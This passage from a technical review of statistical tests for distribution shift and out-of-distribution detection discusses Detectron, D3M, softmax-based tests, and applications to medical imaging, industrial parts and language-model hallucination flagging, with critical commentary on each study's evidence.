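where F₁(v) and F₂(v) are the shares of the two groups that have a probability of at most v for that class. If 10% of the held-out images and 35% of the new ones have a "cat" probability of at most 0.5, D is at least 0.25. With 100 images in each group and ten classes, D has to exceed about 0.245 to be significant after the correction in the third step, so this difference is just large enough.

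Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts in MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adding noise, rotating and moving images, attacking the network, or removing images of one class. The table shows the percentage of shifts detected at the 5% level for different numbers of new images. The domain classifier is a network trained to tell the two groups apart.

| What the test uses | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
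| Softmax probabilities | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Features from an untrained autoencoder | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Raw pixels | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Domain classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| Predicted classes only | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |

Softmax probabilities work much better than predicted classes, probably because a shift often changes the network's confidence before it changes the predicted class. A test that compares all the autoencoder features jointly did about as well as the softmax test on groups of 10 and 20 inputs, but worse on larger groups.

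The test is weaker when a group mixes changed and unchanged images. With 100 images, the softmax test detected 64% of shifts when all the images had changed, but 25% when only 10% had. Using 10,000 images raised the latter figure to 66%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detecting individual outliers may suit such mixtures better. Changes in the mix of classes were also hard to detect. Removing images of one class led to an alarm in 7% of cases with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

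### Detectron

The members of an ordinary ensemble disagree about an unfamiliar input only if differences in their training happen to produce different answers. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) train classifiers to disagree. Changing a classifier's answer for a familiar input is difficult because the same change tends to make its answers for similar training examples wrong. An unfamiliar input has fewer similar training examples, so its answer is easier to change.

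Their method, Detectron, tests a group of N new inputs as follows:

1. Start with a copy of the original classifier.
2. Train it further to give correct answers on the training data and to disagree with the original on the new group. Stop if its performance on validation data falls by more than 5%.
3. Remove the inputs on which it now disagrees, and train another copy to disagree on the rest. Repeat this for up to five copies.
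4. Compute the share of the group on which at least one copy disagreed.
5. Carry out the same procedure on 100 random groups of N held-out in-distribution inputs.
6. Report a shift if the new group's share is above the 95th percentile of the shares in step 5.

The loss that encourages disagreement on a new input is

−(1/(K − 1)) Σ log p_c

where the sum covers every class except the original's answer. If the original says "cat" and the alternatives are "dog" and "rabbit", the loss is smallest when each alternative gets a probability of 0.5. This loss has a weight of 1/(N + 1) for each input, so that disagreeing on the entire group counts for less than getting one more training example right.

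Step 5 is necessary because the test counts disagreements on the same inputs used to train the copies. An overparameterised network can eventually learn to disagree on any group, including a familiar one, and the comparison can then no longer distinguish familiar groups from unfamiliar ones. Training on half of the group and counting disagreements on the other half would allow a standard exact test, but a group of ten is too small to split.

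In the experiments, the null hypothesis is that the new group comes from the training distribution. Ginsberg and colleagues also describe a broader null hypothesis, that the original classifier still generalises to the new inputs. If it does, the copies should disagree no more often on the new group than on an in-distribution group. The calibration groups are all in-distribution, so the 5% false alarm rate may not hold for a group with a harmless shift.

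Detectron was tested on three shifts. CIFAR-10.1 is a new set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 87% to 77% on it. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue, and accuracy falls from 93% to 81% at a hospital that didn't supply training data. The third shift is between heart-disease records from different countries. The table shows how often each test detected the shift, in percent, for groups of 10, 20 and 50 inputs at a 5% false alarm rate. The entropy version of Detectron compares the entropies of the averaged outputs using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

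| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23 / 40 / 74 | 10 / 11 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 32 |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 | 13 / 32 / 64 |
| Softmax outputs of one network | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 | 13 / 22 / 46 |

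Detectron's advantage is clearest on Camelyon17, where ten images are almost always enough to detect the shift. On CIFAR-10.1, the entropy of an ordinary ensemble does about as well with 10 or 20 images, since the differences are smaller than the standard errors of about 5 points. The heart-disease comparison is less fair because Detectron used decision trees, while the ensemble and softmax tests used a neural network that performed much worse on the new patients.

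Counting disagreements in an ordinary ensemble, as in the example with 12 out of 100, detected only 13% of the Camelyon17 groups of 50. Using the entropy of the same ensemble's average output detected 82%. The ensemble's members evidently became less certain at the new hospital without predicting different classes from one another more often.

With about 100 calibration groups, the actual false alarm rate of a test set to 5% could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%, as with 99 calibration examples in a test on single inputs. The rate is even less certain for the heart-disease data, because only about 120 held-out patients were available. Two random groups of 50 would share about 21 patients, so the calibration groups are far from independent.

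Detectron also takes a lot of computation. Calibrating it for one group size can require training 500 classifiers, although this can happen before deployment, and testing each new group then requires up to five more. The softmax test needs one pass per input. Its poor results on small groups matter less when thousands of inputs are available.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

All three shifts in the Detectron experiments reduced performance, so the results don't show whether the test also detects harmless shifts. The softmax test sometimes does. Rabanser and colleagues found that it detected a change in the angle of photographed objects that didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. Their tests also detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

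To judge whether a shift is harmful, they propose training a domain classifier and having someone label the new inputs that it most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. This needs far fewer labels than labeling the whole group, but it can exaggerate the harm because the most unusual inputs may also be the hardest to classify.

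Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, try to separate the two kinds of shift without labels. Their method, D3M, gives the network a Bayesian last layer. For a group of m inputs, it draws many sets of labels and computes how often each set differs from the network's average prediction. The statistic is the highest of these disagreement rates,

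φ = maxₖ (1/m) Σᵢ [label i in set k differs from the average prediction]

where the bracket equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. D3M raises an alarm if φ is at or above a chosen percentile of its values for random held-out groups. It needs no further training and no access to the training data after deployment, which is useful when those data are medical records.

Random draws of the last layer mostly agree, so D3M samples each label from the softmax probabilities instead of taking the top class. An input with two equally likely classes then causes a disagreement about half the time, even if the draws give identical probabilities. D3M's disagreement therefore includes aleatoric uncertainty. This would be a flaw in an OOD detector, but it makes sense for a test of harm because the model makes more errors on a group with more ambiguous inputs.

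Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on hospital records, using a network that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. In one experiment, the network trained on records from before 2018, and its performance hardly changed on later patients. D3M raised few alarms on these patients compared with the other methods. In another experiment, the network trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and performed worse as the share of patients from other age groups rose. All the methods detected this shift when it was large, which makes it less likely that D3M raised few alarms in the first experiment because it lacked power. D3M therefore distinguished a harmless shift from a harmful one in this dataset, but results from one hospital dataset are limited evidence for a general claim.

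On the three datasets from the Detectron experiments, D3M detected 69% of the heart-disease groups of 50 inputs, 74% of the CIFAR-10.1 groups and 99% of the Camelyon17 groups. The heart-disease figure had a standard deviation of 33 points across training runs, so a user might get a much better or worse detector by chance. The comparison with Detectron also seems biased toward D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues state a significance level of 10% but their Detectron figures are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported for 5%.

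The theory behind D3M doesn't establish that more disagreement between classifiers means lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift deteriorating if some other classifier does well on the training distribution but disagrees with the original more often on the new inputs. They argue that accuracy must fall if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is an error term and κ is an upper bound on how much the probability of any set of inputs can differ between the two distributions. But the inputs on which two classifiers disagree are such a set, so disagreement can't rise by more than κ, and no real shift can meet the condition.

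A test can flag new inputs even when accuracy has not fallen, because the original classifier may be right about them even though the training data would have allowed other answers. Conversely, if a hospital changes how it defines a diagnosis, the same patients get different correct labels. The classifier's accuracy falls, but its inputs and outputs stay the same, so no test without labels can detect the drop.

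*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) builds on Detectron to detect harmful shifts, and describes Detectron as the strongest method for groups of fewer than 100 inputs. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), Marchant, Cullen and colleagues prove that minimising Detectron's loss doesn't always maximise disagreement, even with unlimited data.

For example, suppose the classes are "cat", "dog" and "rabbit", and the original classifier labels inputs of a certain kind "cat". Suppose also that, for these inputs, the loss for disagreeing has 1.5 times the weight of the loss for answering correctly. Disagreeing is then the better choice. But the combined loss splits the weight of 1.5 between "dog" and "rabbit", so its minimum is at probabilities of 0.4 for "cat" and 0.3 for each of the others, and the new classifier still answers "cat". This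 mismatch doesn't arise for Camelyon17 or the heart-disease data, which have only two classes. It also doesn't raise the false alarm rate, because Detectron uses the same loss on the calibration groups. Marchant and colleagues propose a loss without this flaw and report that it gives the test more power.

### Finding the unusual inputs

Rejecting the null hypothesis applies to the group as a whole and doesn't identify which inputs are OOD. If the members of an ensemble usually disagree about 5 of 100 inputs and now disagree about 12, we can't tell from the count which disagreements are the extra ones. If the group has shifted because a class is missing, it may contain no OOD inputs.

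Rabanser and colleagues say their tests can't decide whether a given input is OOD, although a domain classifier can rank the inputs by how typical they are of the new group. Detectron also lists the inputs on which its copies disagreed. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the original classifier was more accurate on the remaining inputs, so the list is useful for finding mistakes. Not every input on it is OOD, because the copies also learn to disagree on some familiar inputs. Chan and colleagues include Detectron among the methods they compare with BNN-ARHT, but BNN-ARHT scores single images, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well Detectron tests groups of inputs.

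### Testing the same system every day

A team that monitors a deployed model will test one group after another. With independent daily tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% after 20 days, and the team will have about 18 false alarms a year on average.

The Bonferroni correction would limit the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5%, but a daily p-value would have to be at or below 0.05/365, or about 0.00014, to raise an alarm. To reach that threshold, Detectron would need 7,299 calibration groups instead of 100, and therefore up to about 36,000 classifiers. D3M's calibration takes much less computation because it only requires passes through the network, but the probability of such a rare event can't be estimated reliably from random groups drawn from a small held-out set.

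A sequential test limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole period of monitoring and can raise an alarm at any time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a sequential test whose null hypothesis is that no harmful shift has occurred, meaning that the model's average loss hasn't risen too far above its level under normal conditions. A shift that leaves performance unchanged therefore doesn't count as harmful. The test is designed to detect a harmful shift as soon as possible. Measuring the loss directly requires true labels, however, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that an earlier sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas needs them either immediately or after a delay.

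## Applied data: medicine, industry and language

Image benchmarks usually take their OOD images from another dataset, so a detector has to tell digits from clothing, or animals from house numbers. In a hospital or factory, an unfamiliar input, such as a scan from a rarely used machine or a new part, often looks much like the familiar ones. It can also be unclear whether a detector should flag such an input.

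### Diseased eyes as OOD images

Chan and colleagues tried BNN-ARHT, their test on average features, on photographs of the retina, treating healthy eyes as in-distribution and eyes damaged by diabetes as OOD. They trained a Bayesian LeNet on 50 images of healthy eyes to tell left eyes from right eyes, then tested the detector on 50 images of healthy eyes and 50 of diseased eyes.

| Method | AUROC (%) | Standard deviation between runs |
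|---|---|---|
| BNN-ARHT | 93.44 | 3.8 |
| Kendall and Gal's method | 91.06 | 9.8 |
| Detectron | 90.74 | 9.9 |
| Ensemble of five | 59.67 | 1.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 59.52 | 1.1 |
| Evidential deep learning | 53.01 | 1.9 |

Kendall and Gal's method estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, here from 20 sampled sets of weights. BNN-ARHT's lead of 2.4 points over it could easily be due to chance, because the results varied a great deal between runs, and with 50 images in each group the sampling error alone is about 2.6 points for an AUROC near 93%. The gap of 34 points between BNN-ARHT and dropout is much too large to be due to chance.

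The type of network may account for most of this gap. In their classification experiment, Chan and colleagues also used a Bayesian LeNet for Kendall and Gal's method. If they did the same here, both methods with a Bayesian network scored above 90%, while dropout and the ensemble stayed near 60%. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network also contributed much more than the test did. The comparison doesn't include a softmax score from the same retina network, which would have settled the question.

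It's surprising that this network can detect disease. It could tell left eyes from right eyes by the position of the optic disc, the bright spot where the nerve leaves the eye, without any features for bleeding or fatty deposits. Chan and colleagues also shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels. A typical retinal photograph covers a little over a centimetre, so each pixel spans about 0.2 mm, which is larger than the bulges in blood vessels that mark the mildest stage of the disease. The detector may therefore be responding partly to something else that differs between the two groups, such as brightness or the camera. Testing it on healthy eyes photographed with different cameras would help rule this out.

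Even if the detector responds to disease, a clinic may not need it to flag disease. Disease doesn't change whether an eye is a left or a right eye, so for this network's task the flag is a false alarm unless the disease makes the answer unreliable. A network that screens for diabetic eye disease would train on diseased eyes, so they would be in-distribution. The clinic would want warnings about blurred photographs, unfamiliar cameras and diseases that the network never learned.

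The experiment is closer to screening for disease without using any diseased examples. That could be valuable for rare conditions, which have few images to train on. But diabetic eye disease is common, so a detector for it should be compared with classifiers trained to recognise it.

### Skin lesions and the confidence of dermatologists

Skin clinics also need to separate doubtful diagnoses from reliable ones. In *A Study on Confidence in Classification of Skin Lesions*, Van Molle, Verbelen and colleagues apply their overlap measure to HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 images of skin lesions, using 200 dropout passes for each test image. Their conference abstract gives no results, so it does not estimate the gain over variance or entropy.

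*Dermatologist versus artificial intelligence confidence in dermoscopy diagnosis* (2023) evaluates a network that measures uncertainty by the overlap between classes, but reports no results for OOD detection. In the study, 29 dermatologists diagnosed a series of lesions and rated their confidence, for comparison with the network. The network had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 88%, while the average dermatologist had 68% and 73%. Both performed better when they were more certain.

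The network's uncertainty had almost no correlation with the dermatologists' confidence (R = −0.06, p = 0.77). If the two really are unrelated, the network's uncertainty could alert doctors to lesions they weren't already unsure about. But these figures imply a sample of only about 20 to 30 lesions, assuming a standard correlation test with one data point per lesion. The true correlation could then be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3, so the study can't rule out a moderate tendency for the network and the doctors to be uncertain about the same lesions.

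In work on skin lesions, Combalia, Hueto and colleagues (2020) report in *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks for Dermoscopic Image Classification* that uncertainty from repeated sampling can detect both difficult and OOD images. A clinic may need to treat these two kinds of image differently.

### Rejection across scanners and patient groups

Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) compared overlap directly with three other scores in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*. They trained a network to classify breast density into four categories, using about 108,000 mammograms from 21,729 patients at 33 sites. For each test image they made 100 dropout passes and calculated the maximum softmax score, the variance between passes, entropy and overlap. All four scores use the same trained networks, so differences between them come from the statistic.

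The measure of performance is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if the network agrees with the radiologists' ratings no more often than chance and 1 if it always agrees. Kappa was 0.646 over all patients and rose to 0.682 when the network rejected the most uncertain quarter of cases. Lu and colleagues found that the four scores gave similar overall kappas when the network rejected 20% of cases, so neither overlap nor variance had a clear advantage over the plain softmax score on this measure.

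The scores had different effects on patient groups. The table shows the average difference in kappa between two racial groups, or between two types of scanner, among the cases the network accepted. Lower values mean more equal performance.

| Score | Race, 1% rejected | 10% | 25% | Scanner, 1% rejected | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.082 |
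| Variance | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.061 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Entropy | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.071 |
| Overlap | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.070 | 0.078 |

Raising the rejection rate from 1% to 25% increased the racial disparity with every score. It also increased the disparity between scanners with three of the scores, but reduced it by a third with variance. The racial disparity differs between scores by about as much as it varies between training runs. At 25% rejection, the scanner disparity is lower with variance than with the other scores, by several times the variation between training runs.

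Results for the rarest scanners, grouped as "other", show why variance did better. These scanners supplied 2.5% of the data and had the lowest kappa, 0.551. Their average variance between passes was 0.0059, compared with 0.0032 to 0.0037 for the other three types. But they had the lowest uncertainty of the four types when it was measured by the softmax score or by overlap. A detector using either score would tend to keep the network's least reliable readings.

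On this dataset, disagreement between passes contained information about unfamiliar equipment that the average output lacked. Raina and Schmah found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where disagreement was much less useful than entropy. However, all the scanner types were in the training data, so the study tests rare equipment but not new equipment.

Equal performance on accepted cases can also hide unequal rejection. If rejection based on variance removes most patients from the rare scanners, the remaining readings may be more accurate, but few of those patients get an automated reading, and the disparity measure doesn't count this. The measure also includes noise from very small groups. The smallest racial group is 0.7% of patients, which would be about 55 people in the test set. Rejecting some of them makes their kappa noisier, and this alone tends to increase the measured disparity.

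### New parts on a production line

A factory classifier has to keep up with the conveyor belt, so the time needed for repeated passes can matter as much as their accuracy. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, compared an ordinary network with four kinds of ensemble on computer-generated images of industrial parts. They trained small LeNet-5 networks on five parts and used ten other parts as out-of-distribution inputs.

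Besides a deep ensemble, they tried three cheaper kinds:

- A snapshot ensemble saves copies of a single network at different points during training.
- A batch ensemble shares one weight matrix per layer and multiplies it by a simple pattern for each member. Flipout builds its patterns of signs in the same way, but here the patterns are trainable.
- A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) ensemble trains several subnetworks inside one network.

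The table gives the amount of computation relative to the ordinary network. The entropy column shows roughly where the entropy of the average output peaks for new parts, on a scale from 0 to 2.32 bits.

| Network | Accuracy on known parts | Entropy on new parts | Training time | Prediction time | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.72% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble of 8 | 98.53% | 0.95 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
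| Batch ensemble of 8 | 98.65% | 1.0 | 1.85 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Snapshot ensemble of 8 | 97.15% | 0.75 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| MIMO ensemble of 3 | 96.63% | 0.85 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 1 |

The batch ensemble matched the deep ensemble with a fraction of the prediction time. As with Raina and Schmah's small networks, prediction time might not stay this low for a large network, because the batch ensemble still processes eight copies of every image.

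The snapshot and MIMO ensembles' predictions were also uncertain for new parts, but mostly because each member's predictions were uncertain, not because they differed between members. Most snapshots gave similar predictions, and much of the difference came from a few early ones, saved before the network had finished training.

Detection was still far from reliable. Thuy and Benoit mixed 1,500 images of known parts with 3,000 of new ones and rejected those whose predictions had high entropy. At strict thresholds, about 45% of the ordinary network's accepted answers were correct, compared with about 65% for the deep ensemble. If nearly all the errors were new parts, the ordinary network accepted a new part about 61% as often as a known one, and the deep ensemble about 27% as often. The batch ensemble did better than the deep ensemble at every threshold.

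If only 1% of a factory's parts were new, the same acceptance rates would make new parts about 0.3% of the deep ensemble's accepted images, a much smaller share than in the study. The accuracy among accepted images therefore depends heavily on the mix of parts, and a threshold chosen from the study's mix may not suit a real production line. The study includes no significance test, but the entropies of known parts could serve as calibration scores for conformal p-values.

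The images also leave out some subtler changes. Thuy and Benoit excluded pictures of assembled parts, such as a wheel with and without its nut, because the near-identical pictures would have given the wheel too much weight. However, a factory would want a network trained on complete wheels to notice a missing nut. Computer-generated images probably also lack the dirt, wear and gradual lighting changes that a camera on a real line would record.

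### Twenty answers from a language model

A language model can also give many outputs for one input, but its weights stay fixed. It writes an answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. For each token, it computes a probability distribution over the possible continuations and draws one at random. Asking the same question 20 times can therefore produce 20 different answers.

When all the samples come from one set of weights, their spread doesn't show whether a differently trained model would agree. Suppose a pet classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. Drawing 20 labels at random from this output might give 12 cats and 8 dogs, but the draws only estimate probabilities that a single pass already provides. By the formula for mutual information, the epistemic uncertainty is zero because there is only one set of weights. Sampling is still useful for language because nobody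 can list every possible answer and add up the probabilities of those with the same meaning.

The spread also depends on the sampling settings. A lower temperature, which favours the most likely tokens, makes the answers more alike without changing what the model has learned. A question with many good answers, such as "Name a city in France", produces a large spread even if every answer is right, while a model that learned a false fact may repeat it all 20 times.

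Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, adapt a test for OOD detection to flag questions that a model is likely to answer wrongly:

1. Sample 20 answers to the question.
2. Compute four scores that measure how much the answers differ.
3. Turn each score into a conformal p-value, using a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly.
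4. Sort the four p-values from smallest to largest, and flag the question if the j-th one is at most cj/4 for any j.

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If 16 answers mean "Paris" and 4 mean "Lyon", and every answer has equal weight, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. Alpha semantic entropy groups the answers with a different algorithm. The spectral score uses degrees of similarity instead of separate groups, and lexical similarity compares the wording.

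The null hypothesis is that the question resembles those the model answers correctly. Rejecting it is only weak evidence that the question is OOD, because a model can also answer an in-distribution question incorrectly.

To keep false alarms at or below α, the theory uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli thresholds with an added safety margin ε against an unlucky calibration set:

c = α/((1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4))

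With α = 10% and ε = 0, the four thresholds are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. A single p-value of 0.02 is not enough for a flag, but two are.

In the experiments, however, Li and colleagues chose c empirically to produce a false alarm rate of 10%, which makes the combined test an ordinary score with a fitted threshold. They used 1,000 calibration questions, which they acknowledge is too few for their strong guarantee. With ε = 0.5 and a 10% chance of an unlucky calibration set, that guarantee requires roughly 4,000. A weaker guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets, would need no minimum number, but the formula for c is cautious, so using it would probably flag fewer wrong answers.

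They tested four fairly small models on questions about a given passage (CoQA) and general knowledge questions (TriviaQA). The table shows the percentage of unreliable questions detected at a false alarm rate of 10%, averaged over the four models, with the range in brackets.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 53.3 (50.5–56.7) | 81.0 (75.9–86.6) |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 65.7 (56.3–71.3) | 85.0 (77.8–90.4) |
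| Spectral score | 64.4 (61.1–68.1) | 86.4 (84.8–89.5) |
| Lexical similarity | 61.8 (40.0–72.8) | 44.3 (29.6–57.3) |
| All four combined | 65.4 (57.2–71.0) | 86.7 (81.7–90.9) |

The combined test does about as well as the best single score on each dataset. Its main benefit is that the user doesn't have to know in advance which score will work. For example, lexical similarity was the best score for two of the models on CoQA but the worst for all four on TriviaQA. When the two datasets were mixed and the calibration set had 3,000 questions, the combined test beat the best single score by about 3 points on three models and trailed it by 3 points on Mistral-7B.

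The definition of an unreliable question makes these detection rates look better than they are. Li and colleagues count an answer as correct if its wording is similar enough to a reference answer, and count a question as reliable if at least 18 of its 20 answers are correct. A question with 12 correct answers and 8 different wrong ones is therefore unreliable, and its answers are also inconsistent with each other. The test partly detects this inconsistency, which already contributed to the label. Detection is harder when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and a separate detection rate for such questions would be more informative.

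Li and colleagues also report that calibration questions from a different dataset didn't harm performance and sometimes improved it. Because they tuned c to give 10% false alarms, this result concerns the ranking of questions and doesn't show that the p-values remain valid with such calibration questions.

Sampled answers to multiple-choice questions can be matched without comparing wordings, since each is one of a few options. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) combines conformal prediction with significance testing for these questions. It mentions Fisher's method as a way to combine tests, but the standard version requires independent tests, and several scores computed from the same 20 answers would not be independent.

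### Archived data and systems in use

None of these studies reports results from a system in routine use. The retina, skin-lesion and mammography experiments use existing image collections, the industrial images are computer-generated, and the language-model questions come from public test sets. The study with 29 practising dermatologists compared their confidence with the network's, but didn't measure whether seeing the network's uncertainty improved their diagnoses.

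Archived data can show how well a score ranks cases, but not what happens after a detector raises an alarm. A radiologist who receives 50 false alarms a day may start to ignore them, and one who rarely sees an alarm may trust the readings that the network accepts too much. Equipment has also changed since the trial that supplied the mammograms published its results in 2005, so a network trained on those mammograms would now receive images from many unfamiliar scanners.

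A hospital could collect better evidence by running the detector in the background for several months, without letting it affect patients. Specialists would review the flagged cases and a random sample of the accepted ones. This would give the false alarm rate on current patients and an estimate of how many unfamiliar scans the detector misses. Testing whether the alarms improve decisions would then require a trial in which some doctors see them and others don't.
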